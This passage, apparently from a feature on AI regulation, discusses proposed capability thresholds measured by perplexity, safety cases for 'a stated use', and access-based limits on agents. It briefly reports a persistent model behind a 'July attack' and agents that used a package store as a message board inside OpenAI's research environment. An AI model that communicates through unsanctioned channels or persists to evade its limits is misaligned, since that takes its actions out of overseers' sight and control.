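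The choice of events that reopen a case matters just as much when companies make it jointly. According to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set threshold. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold might therefore not have distinguished the persistent model behind the July attack from ordinary ones. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits, and it would let them move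 as confidence in safety techniques grows. That confidence may grow after several uneventful years, for the reasons Vaughan described.

The hardest objection concerns the words "for a stated use". An aircraft's safety case can specify the speeds, altitudes and weather it covers, but a general-purpose agent may book a flight in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon, with tools its developer has never seen. Hardly any test can represent a use as broad as "general office work", and if the safety case lists particular tasks instead, users will soon give the agent tasks that aren't listed.

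A developer can avoid some of this by describing what the agent can access instead of what people ask it to do. The claim that an agent can't reach the internet, or can't spend more than $100, doesn't depend on the task. But someone has to know everything the agent can access, and OpenAI hadn't expected agents to use a package store as a message board, even in an environment it had built. Such limits are also weakest in the settings where people most want to use agents. OpenAI says that a model gets broader access once it leaves the research environment, and that safety then depends more on the model's behaviour and the controls in the product.
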